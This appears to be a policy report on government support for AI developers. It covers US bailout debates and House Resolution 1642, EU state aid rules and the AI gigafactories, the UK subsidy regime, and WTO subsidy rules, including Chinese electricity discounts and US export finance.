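Warren, the banking committee's senior Democrat, wrote to Sacks and the science office's director on 18 November. She asked what support they planned, whether they had met OpenAI to discuss it, and whether anyone had prepared an "explicit or implicit backstop". She suspected OpenAI of deliberately entangling itself with the government and the economy so that officials would have to rescue it. That is possible, but a company that only wanted cheap finance would have made the same requests.

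On 29 January 2026, Warren wrote to Altman to ask under what circumstances OpenAI would seek a bailout. The White House had not yet replied to her earlier letter, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026). By then, OpenAI had committed to spend nearly $1.4 trillion over eight years and had lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025. In both letters, Warren calls tax credits and loan guarantees important tools, but she objects to terms that leave taxpayers with the losses and investors with the profits.

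### Public shares in AI companies

The government could answer that complaint by taking a share of the profits. Altman has offered it 5 per cent of OpenAI, and the administration considered the offer, according to Townhall's opinion column *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a much larger scheme, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would create a federal fund with stakes in the major AI companies. Broadband Breakfast reports that Sanders estimates the fund would be worth about $7 trillion and would pay every American a $1,000 dividend. Paying that to roughly 340 million people would cost $340 billion, or just under 5 per cent of the fund.

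The case for public stakes is strongest where taxpayers already carry some of the risk, because a government that would probably pay for a developer's collapse should also share in its success. The US Treasury followed this principle in 2008, when it took rights to buy shares in the banks it rescued.

The Townhall column objects that a stake gives the company a reason to expect rescue, because a government would hesitate to let its own investment fail. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion owes $200 billion, and giving the government 5 per cent of its shares raises the chance of rescue from 25 to 50 per cent. With the default risk assumed above, the developer would save about $1.6 billion a year in interest, and would take about 31 years to recover the $50 billion its shares were worth. A company that made such an offer would probably be hoping for goodwill on other matters too.

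A 5 per cent stake also gives the government little financial reason for a rescue, because it would recover only five cents of each dollar it saved for shareholders. The political reason could be much stronger, especially with Sanders's fund. If AI shares halved, the fund would lose $3.5 trillion and the dividend might stop, so voters would have a direct interest in rescuing the companies. Congress could weaken the link between public ownership and rescues by forbidding the fund to put new money into a company in difficulty.

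Ownership creates a further problem for people who accept the safety argument. If a limit on training cut the developer's value by a tenth, the government would lose $5 billion on its 5 per cent stake. Regulators might still impose the limit, but the treasury would have a reason to oppose it.

### The House resolution, clause by clause

On 29 October 2026, Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters, with 11 other House Democrats, introduced House Resolution 1642. The resolution is non-binding, so passing it would record the House's opinion without changing any law. According to its title, Congress must refuse "any additional funds or exceptional regulatory support" to companies or financial institutions facing collapse because of stress in the AI market, and must help harmed Americans instead.

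The American Prospect magazine obtained a draft of the U.S. House of Representatives resolution before its introduction. Three clauses in the draft list what the House would oppose. Clause 1(A) covers any measure to rescue insolvent "artificial intelligence-related firms" or to shield their executives from accountability for reckless conduct. Clause 1(B) covers special assistance from federal agencies, including emergency loans from the Federal Reserve, debt guarantees, capital injections and use of the Exchange Stabilization Fund, a Treasury fund originally meant to defend the dollar. This clause also covers such assistance to financial firms with exposure to AI. Clause 1(C) covers any other federal money spent to keep insolvent AI firms out of bankruptcy.

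None of these clauses repeats the words "exceptional regulatory support", which leaves the most original part of the resolution undefined. The closest wording is "any measure" in clause 1(A), which could include waiving a rule for a failing company. A workable definition might be regulatory relief that an agency grants because a company or its lenders are in trouble, and would not grant to a healthy company.

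Under clause 2(A) of the resolution, insolvent AI firms would close or reorganise through ordinary bankruptcy, and insolvent financial firms would go through the existing procedures for failed institutions. Clause 2(B) calls for these proceedings to promote competition and give priority to pension holders. Under clause 2(C), executives who took excessive risks or broke the law would pay penalties and return their gains, along with any yachts or survival bunkers they had bought. The resolution also calls for the federal government to spend on jobs, housing and unemployment insurance, and to protect pension funds, according to the Congressional Progressive Caucus' *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout* (2026).

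The word "insolvent" leaves a large gap because a solvent developer could still receive a guarantee. The House could adopt the resolution and then grant everything OpenAI requested in October 2025. Governments also tend to step in before a company is formally insolvent, when it has run short of cash but officials can still describe it as sound. The term "artificial intelligence-related" is too broad. Without a definition, it could include a chipmaker, landlord or power company that depends on data centres.

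The resolution does not mention training either. A bankrupt developer can keep operating while a court supervises its debts, as airlines have done, and it might continue to train models. If it closed, a rival could buy its chips cheaply and train models on them. The resolution's case is about debt, share prices and the memory of 2008, though some of its supporters also worry about the technology itself. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, endorsed it, and Casar leads a separate bill with Sanders to ban artificial superintelligence.

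The resolution will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'* reports that Casar wants a vote early in the next Congress. Waters is in line to chair the House Financial Services Committee. In the Senate, Adam Schiff plans a similar non-binding resolution. Schiff (2026) wrote on 19 November that no AI company was too big to fail. Four days later, Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026) relayed a report that he would introduce the measure when Congress returned from its Thanksgiving recess. As of 5 December, there was no report that he had introduced it.

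### Overt and covert bailouts

After the American savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s, the law professor Cheryl Block divided bailouts into overt and covert ones. An overt bailout gives a failing business cash or a credit guarantee. A covert bailout props up a distressed business in ways that hide the purpose and the beneficiary, such as loosening regulations, cutting taxes or protecting the business from competitors. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer's *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* uses this division to argue that the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act is a covert bailout of the AI industry.

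This is the permitting bill that senators released on 30 September. The Senate passed it by 62 votes to 33 in November, and the House by 249 to 176 on 1 December. President Trump signed it two days later, according to The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026). It sets a two-year timeline for major environmental reviews and a 150-day window for many lawsuits against projects, according to Down To Earth's *US House passes bill to fast-track energy projects, limit environmental scrutiny* (2026). It also stops later administrations from revoking permits that earlier ones granted.

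The law's supporters describe it as a general infrastructure reform. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat known for work on climate change and one of the bill's four authors, expects it to cut electricity costs, create over 100,000 jobs and greatly reduce emissions, according to Mother Jones' *Congress passes massive and controversial energy permitting bill* (2026). CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* reports that Energy Secretary Chris Wright said permitting was holding up more than a trillion dollars of approved projects. Labour unions, clean-energy companies and the fossil-fuel industry all backed the bill.

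KSL's *Trump signs Sen. Mike Lee's permitting reform bill into law* reports that data-centre operators have to plan to pay for the extra electricity demand they create or build their own power sources.

Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer reply that utilities need only obtain "reasonable financial assurances" from a data centre's owner or operator, which is often a shell company with few assets of its own. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on power lines for a data centre and holds assurances worth $600 million. If the owner fails after paying $200 million, other customers or the utility's shareholders lose the $200 million that the assurances don't cover. The risk is real, as telecoms companies left similar debts behind when the dot-com bubble burst. But without any assurances, the loss would be $800 million.

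The law doesn't fit Block's definition of a covert bailout well. AI shares fell sharply in November, but Congress had been negotiating over permits for years, and the largest data-centre companies were not in distress. Trump also said openly that the law would enable new data centres, and its benefits extend to solar farms, pipelines and mines. Faster permits can save a data centre more than a tax break does, so the law is valuable to the industry, but calling it a bailout confuses help for a growing business with the rescue of a failing one. In its campaign against a bailout, the AI Now Institute also confuses the two when it lists federal investments in AI companies and help with their foreign sales.

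Two other measures that Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer criticise come closer. In the summer of 2026, the US Securities and Exchange Commission signalled that it was exempting some data-centre debt from key requirements, which makes risky debt easier to sell. On 12 November, as investors were selling AI shares, the White House urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents. The timing of the second measure suggests a response to distress, though the White House said it was updating old rules. Block's definition depends on a measure's purpose, and officials can nearly always give another reason for changing a regulation.

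### Why lenders may not believe a promise

A promise not to rescue AI companies reduces the implicit guarantee only if lenders believe it. Suppose a rescue would cost the public $100 billion, while letting several companies collapse would cost the economy $300 billion. Before a crisis, the government does best to rule out a rescue, so that lenders charge for the risk and companies borrow less. Once the crisis arrives, the loans have been made and a rescue saves a net $200 billion. Lenders can foresee this, so they may discount the promise. Economists call this problem time inconsistency.

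Sacks's argument that other developers would replace a failed one is good if only one fails. Its customers would move to rivals, and the damage might be far below the cost of a rescue. The argument is much weaker if demand for AI slumps and several developers fail together. Circular financing makes simultaneous failures more likely, because the chipmakers and cloud companies that have backed developers would lose money at the same time. A government that considers AI vital to its competition with China would have another reason to break a promise not to rescue AI companies.

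Aid to ordinary people could therefore do more to make the promise credible than the refusals in the House resolution. If $30 billion of aid to workers and local governments reduced the damage from a collapse to $60 billion, letting the companies fail would cost $90 billion in all, less than the $100 billion rescue. Protecting pension funds is harder to reconcile with the promise, because if the funds held a fifth of a developer's bonds and the government covered their losses, it would in effect have guaranteed a fifth of the developer's debt.

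### What binding law could add

The United States tried to make such a promise binding after 2008. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act lets the Federal Reserve lend to companies other than banks in an emergency, and the Fed used this power to save the insurer AIG. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires emergency lending programmes to be open to a broad group of borrowers. The Fed may not design a programme to save a single company, may not lend to insolvent borrowers, and needs the Treasury secretary's approval. In this respect, clause 1(B) of the House resolution largely restates existing law.

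The Treasury and the central bank still have wide discretion. Manríquez (2026), in *‘Let Them Fail’*, notes that neither emergency lending nor the Exchange Stabilization Fund needs a new vote in Congress, and that the programmes of 2020 showed how far the central bank's power could stretch. Under the central bank's own rules, a programme counts as broad only if at least five companies are eligible. A programme to buy data-centre bonds could easily meet that condition and keep several frontier developers supplied with computing without naming any of them.

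Congress could close this route by barring the central bank and the Treasury from buying or guaranteeing the debts of companies that train models above a compute threshold, or of data centres leased mainly to them. The ban would have to apply to solvent companies as well. This is a serious drawback, because lenders may refuse even sound borrowers in a panic, and emergency lending exists to keep those borrowers in business. Congress could let the central bank lend to banks that hold AI debt but not to the developers themselves. Banks would still expect some protection, so regulators would also need to limit how much banks lend to the industry.

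A later Congress can repeal any such ban, and there is a precedent. In 2008 the Treasury used the Exchange Stabilization Fund to guarantee money-market funds, which many savers treat like bank accounts. Congress barred it from doing so again, but suspended the ban in March 2020 when the pandemic frightened investors. Still, a ban means that supporters of a rescue must win a public vote within days, and lenders can't be sure they will succeed. If a ban cut lenders' estimate of the chance of rescue from 50 to 20 per cent, the developer in the first example would pay about 6.6 per cent interest instead of 5.6, or $97 million more a year.

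The incoming Democratic majorities could adopt the non-binding resolutions without Trump's agreement, but a binding ban would need his signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Overriding a veto would therefore take dozens of Republican votes.

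## How European Union subsidy control applies to AI training

The European Union's treaty bars member states from subsidising companies unless the European Commission, the EU's executive, has approved the subsidy or exempted that kind of subsidy in advance. EU law calls these subsidies state aid. An American state, by contrast, can subsidise a data centre unless some law stops it. If Virginia were an EU member state, it would have needed the Commission's permission for its data-centre exemption, and so would every neighbour that tried to match it.

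### What makes support state aid

Under Article 107 of the treaty, support is state aid only if it meets all five conditions. It must come from a member state's resources, and the state must be responsible for the decision. It must give an advantage to an undertaking, meaning anyone who sells goods or services on a market. It must be selective, a condition close to specificity under the WTO test. It must also threaten competition and affect trade between member states, which is easy to show for an AI company that sells across borders.

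A university that trains a model for independent research is not acting as an undertaking, so a government can give it free supercomputer time without granting state aid. If the university sells access to the model, the state aid rules apply. The American dispute over sales tax hardly arises in the EU, because businesses in any industry can normally reclaim the value added tax they pay on servers.

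Officials use the private-investor test to determine whether a subsidy gives an advantage. They ask whether a private investor, lender or seller in the state's position would have accepted the same terms, given what the state knew when it decided. The state can count dividends and rent as returns but not jobs or technological independence, since a private owner would not profit from them.

A state that invests alongside private companies, at the same time and on the same terms, normally passes the test if the private share is substantial. According to Gobierno de Canarias' *Noticias* (2026), in August 2026 the Commission cleared a joint venture between SETT, a Spanish state-owned company, and three private partners: the bank Santander, the telecoms company Telefónica and an AI infrastructure firm. This was a merger decision, so it did not settle whether SETT's money was aid. SETT's money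 probably was not aid if it paid the same price for its shares as Santander.

### Half-price computing for a developer

Suppose a member state owns AI chips and sells a developer computing time worth €500 million at half the market price. If the market price is €2 per chip-hour, that is 250 million chip-hours. On the chips assumed earlier, this is enough for a training run of about 3.6 × 10^26 operations, roughly 70 per cent of Grok 4's training compute. The offer meets all five conditions because the state gives up revenue and chooses the developer itself, and the developer competes with others across Europe.

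aid = market value − price paid = €500 million − €250 million = €250 million

The developer would dispute the market value. If cloud companies give every customer of this size a 20 per cent discount, the time is worth €400 million and the aid falls to €150 million. If the developer also gave the state shares worth €150 million, there would be no aid. The state might argue that its chips would otherwise have stood idle and that a private owner would also have sold the time cheaply, but it would have to show that nobody else would have paid more, which would be easiest to prove with an open auction.

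The developer's €250 million of aid is far above the exemption for small amounts, which is €300,000 over three years. The General Block Exemption Regulation covers larger sums and lets governments grant certain kinds of aid without prior approval if they limit the harm to competition, as the European Commission's *Review of the General Block Exemption Regulation* explains. For each company and project, it allows up to €35 million for industrial research and €25 million for experimental development, the stage closest to a finished product. The regulation expires at the end of 2026, and its draft successor adds a category called applied research, according to Lexxion's *The Draft New GBER*. The Commission expects the new version to take effect in early 2027, Legal 500's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports.

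The state therefore has to notify the Commission and wait. The most likely ground for approval is the Commission's 2022 framework for research aid, which sets a ceiling as a share of the project's costs. For a large company, the ceilings work out as follows:

| How the Commission classifies the project | Ceiling | Most aid allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental development costing €500 million | 25% | €125 million |
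| The same, with results shared widely | 40% | €200 million |
| Experimental development costing €1 billion | 25% | €250 million |
| Industrial research costing €500 million | 50% | €250 million |

Training a model for sale looks more like experimental development than industrial research. The full discount fits under the lower ceiling for experimental development only if total costs reach €1 billion, so the developer would have good reason to include the costs of its staff, data and failed experiments in the project.

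The developer must also show that the aid changes what it does. It must apply before work starts and explain, preferably with internal documents, what it would do without the money. The aid should be no larger than the project's shortfall. If the project costs €500 million and is expected to bring in €400 million in today's money, after allowing for a normal profit, the developer can receive at most €100 million. The Commission might also require the developer to repay some of the aid if the model earns more than forecast, or to publish some of its research.

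A simple case takes about two months once the notification is complete, but an in-depth investigation can add 18 months or more. The state is not allowed to provide the cheap computing in the meantime. If the compute used in the largest runs keeps growing fivefold a year, it will grow about elevenfold in 18 months, so a developer in a hurry may prefer to pay full price elsewhere. The Commission can also refuse the aid. Legal 500 reports that in November 2026 the Commission found that Poland's plan to support the expansion of a MAN truck factory broke the rules, so Poland cannot pay the aid.

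If the state provides the computing before the Commission approves it, the aid is unlawful, and a rival can ask a national court to stop it. If the Commission then rejects the aid, even an unwilling state must recover it with interest. The Commission can order recovery of aid granted up to ten years earlier. In 2016 it ordered Ireland to collect €13 billion from Apple. Ireland challenged the order, but the EU's highest court upheld it in 2024. In the invented case, recovery after three years at 5 per cent interest would cost the developer about €289 million, which would remove its financial advantage but leave it with the model.

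### Joint projects and national schemes

The treaty has a separate ground for approving aid to "important projects of common European interest", in which several member states support one ambitious programme. The usual minimum is four states. Their aid can cover a project's entire funding shortfall, but the benefits must spread beyond the companies and countries that take part, and the aid cannot pay for ordinary commercial production.

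In December 2023 the Commission approved up to €1.2 billion from seven member states for a common project in cloud and edge computing (processing data close to where people use it). The project may help European companies that run AI models, but it was not designed to train a frontier model. The Commission does not seem to have published a decision on any national scheme for frontier training. A government that wanted to fund a single large training run could try to have it accepted as part of a common project, but it would have to persuade several other governments to pay as well.

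### AI factories and gigafactories

The clearest European support for AI training comes from the EU itself, through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, in which the EU and European governments pool money for supercomputers. Its AI factories combine supercomputers with technical help for researchers and companies. According to EuroHPC slides published on the Polish government's website, investment in the factories is €2.6 billion, for 19 sites in 16 countries.

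The most powerful AI factory, JUPITER in Germany, has computing capacity equivalent to about 24,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If the whole machine trained one model at 40 per cent of peak speed, it would take about four months to reach 10^26 operations. In practice many users share the machine, and the EU expects the AI factories to develop mainly middle-range models.

Gigafactories are meant to go further. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), in force since January, gives EuroHPC JU the power to support them and names "the next generation of frontier AI models" as a reason. The EU may pay for up to 17 per cent of a gigafactory's computing equipment or buy computing time of the same value, and one or more governments have to at least match its contribution. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) chose to buy time and invited bids for seven sites:

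| | Medium sites (four planned) | Large sites (three planned) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size at first, in H100 equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum size after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money for each site at first | €100 million | €200 million |
| Possible EU money for each expansion | €400 million | €800 million |
| Days to reach 10^26 operations after expansion | 39 | 29 |

The last row is a calculation that assumes every chip works on one model at the same utilisation as before. The EU's share is €5 billion, and matching contributions would bring the public total to €10 billion. Only €1 billion of the EU's money is firm, because the rest depends on the budget for 2028 to 2034. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission hopes for another €20 billion from private investors.

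Eighteen member states signed the purchasing agreement, and bidding for the gigafactories closed on 12 November 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* (2026), EuroHPC JU expects to choose the winners by early 2027, who will then have up to 18 months after signing to start operating.

### Why EU money is not state aid

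Article 107 covers aid from member states, so money that the EU controls and awards itself falls outside it. The matching money from national governments is harder to classify. EuroHPC JU has tried to keep governments from influencing the awards by making them commit their money in advance and giving them no role in choosing the winners. According to an FAQ it published, this supports the "non-imputability" of the decision to any state. A government would put this in doubt even by offering money only for a project entirely on its own soil.

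The design evidently aims to keep the matching money outside state aid control. A losing bidder could still object that each government chose to pay for a site on its own territory, and the courts might agree. If governments exceed the EU's contribution to get extra computing time, EuroHPC JU requires the excess to follow state aid rules.

In a 2025 discussion draft, EuroHPC JU considered grants for up to 35 per cent of a gigafactory's computing equipment, and listed clarifying the state aid rules among its next steps. Buying computing time instead of giving grants helps avoid state aid, because a public body that pays a competitive price gives the seller no advantage under the private-investor test. But Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* points out that investors finance a gigafactory knowing that the public has guaranteed part of its revenue. That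 guarantee probably lets them borrow more cheaply. EuroHPC JU expects bidders to offer large discounts in return, so the public may get some of the value back.

The clearest subsidy goes to users of the computing time. The Council of the European Union allows the EU to give its share of that time free to European projects that develop open frontier models. The EU would choose the projects through a competition. Small companies and fast-growing ones also pay nothing for computing time they use for innovation work. Operators must try to reserve a single block of chips for very large training runs when the public buyers ask for one. EU subsidy control thus leaves room for a programme that deliberately supports frontier training.

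Each national government decides who uses its share of the time. If one sold its share to a single developer at half price, it would need the Commission's approval, as in the invented case.

Public buyers will get at most roughly a third of a gigafactory's capacity, and the operator can sell the rest. EuroHPC JU lets hyperscalers become major customers, so a European gigafactory could be used to train an American model. Foreign customers who might threaten the EU's security or autonomy need a public board's approval to get access.

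### Subsidies from outside the EU

State aid control would put European companies at a disadvantage if their foreign rivals could bring unlimited subsidies into the EU market. The Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which has applied since July 2023, lets the Commission act against this. Unlike countervailing duties, which work only on imported goods, it covers services, and so it can apply to access to an AI model. The Commission has three ways to open a case:

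| Occasion | When the company must notify |
|---|---|
| Merger, takeover or new joint venture | The target, the joint venture or one of the merging companies has EU sales of at least €500 million, and the companies involved received over €50 million from non-EU governments in three years |
| Public contract | The contract is worth at least €250 million, and the bidder received at least €4 million from one non-EU country in three years |
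| Any other activity in the EU | Never, but the Commission can investigate on its own initiative |

Every financial contribution counts toward the thresholds, including sales to a foreign government at a fair price. The Commission decides afterwards whether any contribution was a subsidy. Bidders for the gigafactories have to report such contributions, and so do their main subcontractors and suppliers, which could include an American cloud company or chipmaker.

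The merger threshold would miss some important deals. If a Gulf state fund gave a developer €2 billion to buy a European AI company with sales of €300 million, the developer would not automatically have to notify the Commission, although the Commission could ask for a notification before the deal closed. A minority stake that brings no control, like Google's in Anthropic, does not count as a merger.

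The regulation can apply to an American developer that sells in the EU. The federal write-off for equipment would be a weak basis for a case because every business can claim it. Virginia's exemption is specific to data centres, but the Commission would have to show that a saving of about 5 per cent on servers in Virginia distorts competition in Europe. Washington has not guaranteed OpenAI's debts, but a federal guarantee would make a much stronger case because the regulation treats unlimited guarantees and aid to failing companies as especially likely to distort competition. The Commission might also hesitate for political reasons. The gigafactories need American chips, and after a trade deal with the United States the Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure them, as The Brussels Times reports.

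Gulf developers are the easiest legal targets because their governments often own them or invest in them directly. In a 2024 telecoms case, the Commission let the Emirati group e& buy most of PPF Telecom's European business only after e& agreed to give up an unlimited state guarantee. A state-owned developer that bought a large European AI company could face the same demand.

Chinese support is harder to measure, because it may come through local governments, state banks and cheap power. If a company refuses to provide information, the Commission can decide on the facts it has. But a developer that lets anyone download its model may sell almost nothing in the EU, even if thousands of European firms use the model. The Commission would then struggle to show that the developer does business there.

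### The British alternative

The United Kingdom left the EU's system and now applies its own Subsidy Control Act 2022. British authorities don't need permission to grant a subsidy, but they must check it against a list of principles and publish it. A competitor can then challenge the subsidy in the Competition Appeal Tribunal, which can order the recipient to repay it. For the largest subsidies, the competition authority first writes a report, but the government can ignore its advice.

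In the hypothetical case, a British ministry could wait a few weeks for this report and then provide the discounted computing. The developer would avoid a long investigation. Competitors could bring a challenge, but they usually have only about a month to do so, and they need the money and the will.

Some of the British rules would suit a law on AI subsidies. One principle is that a subsidy should change what the recipient does and should not normally cover costs it would have paid anyway. The act also forbids authorities to make a subsidy conditional on a company moving from one part of the country to another. A similar American ban would have limited the contest between Virginia and its neighbours, although states could still bid for new data centres.

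### Competition and danger

European Union subsidy control addresses concerns about waste and subsidy races fairly well. It requires governments to show that aid is necessary and limits how far they can outbid one another. It does much less to address fears about the technology itself, because the Commission assesses whether aid distorts competition, not whether the model is dangerous.

The requirement that aid must change behaviour conflicts with the safety argument for restricting subsidies, because it steers aid towards training runs that would not otherwise happen. The rules also reward developers for sharing their results widely by raising the maximum aid they can receive.

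Remedies for foreign subsidies can have the same effect. When the Emirati oil company ADNOC bought the German chemicals maker Covestro in 2025, the Commission accepted a promise to share some of Covestro's patents with other companies. That was a sensible way to protect competition in chemicals, but if a subsidised AI developer had to license its training methods to rivals, more companies could build dangerous models.

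The Commission could still use state aid control to enforce a safety rule if another EU law contained one. In a 2020 case about the Hinkley Point C nuclear plant, the EU's highest court held that the Commission cannot approve aid for an activity that breaks EU environmental law. By the same reasoning, if the EU AI Act prohibited training above a certain size without particular safeguards, a member state could not get approval to subsidise a training run that lacked them. The act currently imposes duties on the developers of the most capable models but sets no upper limit on training.

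The Commission could also change its guidelines to make approval unlikely for aid to training above a compute threshold, without amending the treaty. Under its 2022 guidelines on climate and energy aid, it is already unlikely to approve support for new investment in the most polluting fossil fuels, so it weighs harm to outsiders as well as competitors. A similar guideline for AI training would bind the Commission when it judged national aid, but would not apply to the EU's own spending on gigafactories.

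## What trade rules cover and what a new agreement could add

EU subsidy control binds only the EU's member states and companies that do business there, while WTO rules apply to 166 members, including the United States and China. If support meets the WTO's three-part test for a subsidy, the subsidies agreement determines how other countries can respond. Their options depend on how the subsidy affects trade in goods, so the rules fit AI training badly.

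### Prohibited subsidies, harmful subsidies and import duties

The subsidies agreement, which the US government's Trade Compliance Center reproduces in full, prohibits outright any subsidy that depends on exports or on using domestic goods instead of imported ones. A country that complains about either kind does not have to show harm. If a WTO panel upholds the complaint, the subsidising government must withdraw the subsidy without delay.

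Every other specific subsidy is "actionable", meaning it is lawful until it harms another member. The harm can be injury to a competing industry, the loss of benefits from a negotiated tariff cut, or "serious prejudice", such as lost sales or depressed prices. A government that loses such a case has six months to withdraw the subsidy or remove the harm. Until the end of 1999, subsidies worth more than 5 per cent of a product's value were presumed to cause serious prejudice unless the subsidising government proved otherwise. That presumption lapsed on the same day as the exemption for research aid in Article 8.

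An importing country can also charge a countervailing duty, without going to the WTO first, if subsidised imports injure its own producers. Suppose a province gives a maker of AI servers $50 million, and the company exports 10,000 servers at $100,000 each. The subsidy is $5,000 a server, or 5 per cent, and the duty cannot be higher than that. Officials have to drop the case if the subsidy is worth less than 1 per cent of the product's value.

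The agreement defines this duty as a charge on "merchandise". If the province instead gives the $50 million to a company that keeps the servers at home and sells computing time abroad over the internet, no merchandise passes through customs, so the duty can't be charged.

### The gap for services

Most customers of frontier AI developers pay for answers from a model on the developer's servers, which is a service, rather than buying the model itself. The WTO's services agreement has one article on subsidies, Article XV, in which members acknowledge that subsidies can distort trade in services and commit to negotiating rules. Three decades later, they have not agreed on any. For now, a member harmed by another's subsidy can ask for talks, and the other member must give the request "sympathetic consideration".

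Under the services agreement, a government that has promised to treat foreign suppliers of a service as well as its own may also have to offer them the same subsidies. Many governments excluded subsidies when they made these promises. A government that didn't can comply by also subsidising the foreign-owned developers on its territory, which would increase subsidised training.

Downloadable models are harder to classify, because members disagree about whether digital products fall under the rules for goods or those for services. From 1998 members promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as software downloads. The promise lapsed on 30 March 2026, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026), although 60 members have agreed to a permanent ban on such duties among themselves. A government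 outside that group could now try to tax downloads of a subsidised Chinese model, but a duty set as a percentage of the price would raise little because the developers of such models usually give them away.

### Appeals that nobody hears

Even where the rules apply, a government that loses a case can stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing it. The WTO's Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocks new appointments. It did so for the 102nd time on 24 November 2026, when 132 members proposed to fill the vacancies, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

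The closest parallel to current AI subsidies is a case about clean energy. Under the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, the United States gave a bonus tax credit to energy projects built with American steel and components. China complained to the WTO in March 2024, and in January 2026 a panel ruled that the bonus was a prohibited subsidy and recommended its withdrawal by 1 October (Reuters, *WTO panel backs China in case against US clean energy subsidies*, 2026). The United States did not dispute the violation and argued only that the bonus protected public morals, according to Naidu's *Into the Void* (2026), a paper for the South Centre, a research organisation of developing countries. It lost and appealed in February, which blocked the ruling. Naidu counts more than thirty rulings that governments have blocked by appealing, though the head of the WTO's legal division put the number at 25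 in September.

Some WTO members have set up an interim arrangement in which arbitrators hear appeals instead. It now has 61 members, and its arbitrators have resolved two appeals so far, according to the WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. China and the EU belong to it, but the United States does not.

Governments can also invoke the WTO's security exception, which lets a member take action it considers necessary for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including the supply of its armed forces and an emergency in international relations. A WTO panel ruled in 2019 that judges may check whether those circumstances exist. The United States wants each government to decide for itself, which Naidu warns would give powerful countries immunity. Frontier models have military uses, so both the United States and China could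 claim the exception for almost any training subsidy.

### Cheap electricity for Chinese chips

No single figure covers China's support for AI. The third round of its national semiconductor fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan in capital (about $48 billion), and a national AI investment fund started in January 2025 has about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). The state-owned Bank of China promised the AI industry at least a trillion yuan in financing over five years. These sums are not the value of the subsidy, which depends on how much better the terms are than the market's. If the bank lent the full trillion at one percentage point below the market rate, the benefit would be 10 billion yuan a year, or roughly $1.4 billion.

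The support most relevant to training is cheap power. Chinese local governments cut electricity bills by up to half for some of the largest data centres if they use domestic chips, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Semafor's *China slashes big data centers' electric bills* (2025). Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia lead the programme, and the discounts seem designed to make up for the lower efficiency of Chinese chips, according to TechRadar's *China offers Alibaba and other domestic giants half-price data center energy*. If domestic chips need 40 per cent more electricity for the same work, a company that switches to them and gets the full discount pays 70 per cent of its old bill instead of 140 per cent.

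At an assumed price of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, the discount would save a 100-megawatt data centre about $26 million a year, or 3 per cent of the rental income of the hypothetical American data centre of the same size. By the earlier delay formula, losing support worth 3 per cent of training costs would delay a developer by about eight days. That share could easily be double for less efficient chips, but half-price electricity would still save only a small part of the cost of frontier training.

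If the reports are accurate, the discount is very probably a prohibited subsidy. It gives data centres an advantage only if they use domestic goods, as the American energy bonus did. The United States could bring a case without proving that Nvidia had lost any sales.

Winning the case would do little to limit training, because only the condition about chips breaks the rule. China could comply by offering cheap power to every large data centre, including those with Nvidia chips, and the subsidy would then support more training. To challenge that wider subsidy, the complainant would have to bring a new case and show harm to trade in some product.

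China denies breaking any rules. Xinhua's *China's industrial subsidy policy strictly within WTO rules* (2026) quotes the foreign ministry's response to an OECD report in June. The OECD report found that industrial subsidies worldwide were at their highest since the global financial crisis, largely because of China. It covers industry in general and gives little information about how much reaches AI developers. Other governments have limited means of finding out. WTO members had to report their 2025 subsidies by mid-2025, but by October 2026 only 73 had done so and 93 had not, according to the WTO's *Transparency remains core priority in work of subsidies committee* (2026).

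### American export finance

A United States programme may also involve prohibited subsidies. In May 2026, the Export-Import Bank (EXIM), a federal agency that helps foreigners buy American products, launched ExportAI, which offers loans, guarantees and insurance for exports of chips, servers, data-centre equipment, models and software. EXIM (2026) said the initiative could unlock "potentially billions in financing". It is now called ExportSI because a presidential order in September replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal language.

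Companies can also form consortia that sell a complete package, from hardware to applications. In *AI Consortia*, the US Department of Commerce promises the consortia it selects faster handling of export licences and priority access to federal finance. Alper and Nellis report in *Trump administration seeks to supercharge US AI exports with billions in financing* that sensitive technology, such as advanced chips, needs an export licence before a loan can be made.

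EXIM has loosened its usual rules on American content for these deals. In an example on its website, counting some foreign parts increases the bank's support for a transaction by more than $80 million, or about a third. The bank has over $100 billion of unused lending capacity, according to The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports*, and one proposal would raise its total limit to $205 billion. However, its authority expires in December 2026. *US Exim Bank faces December renewal deadline* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Congress must decide whether to renew it or close the bank.

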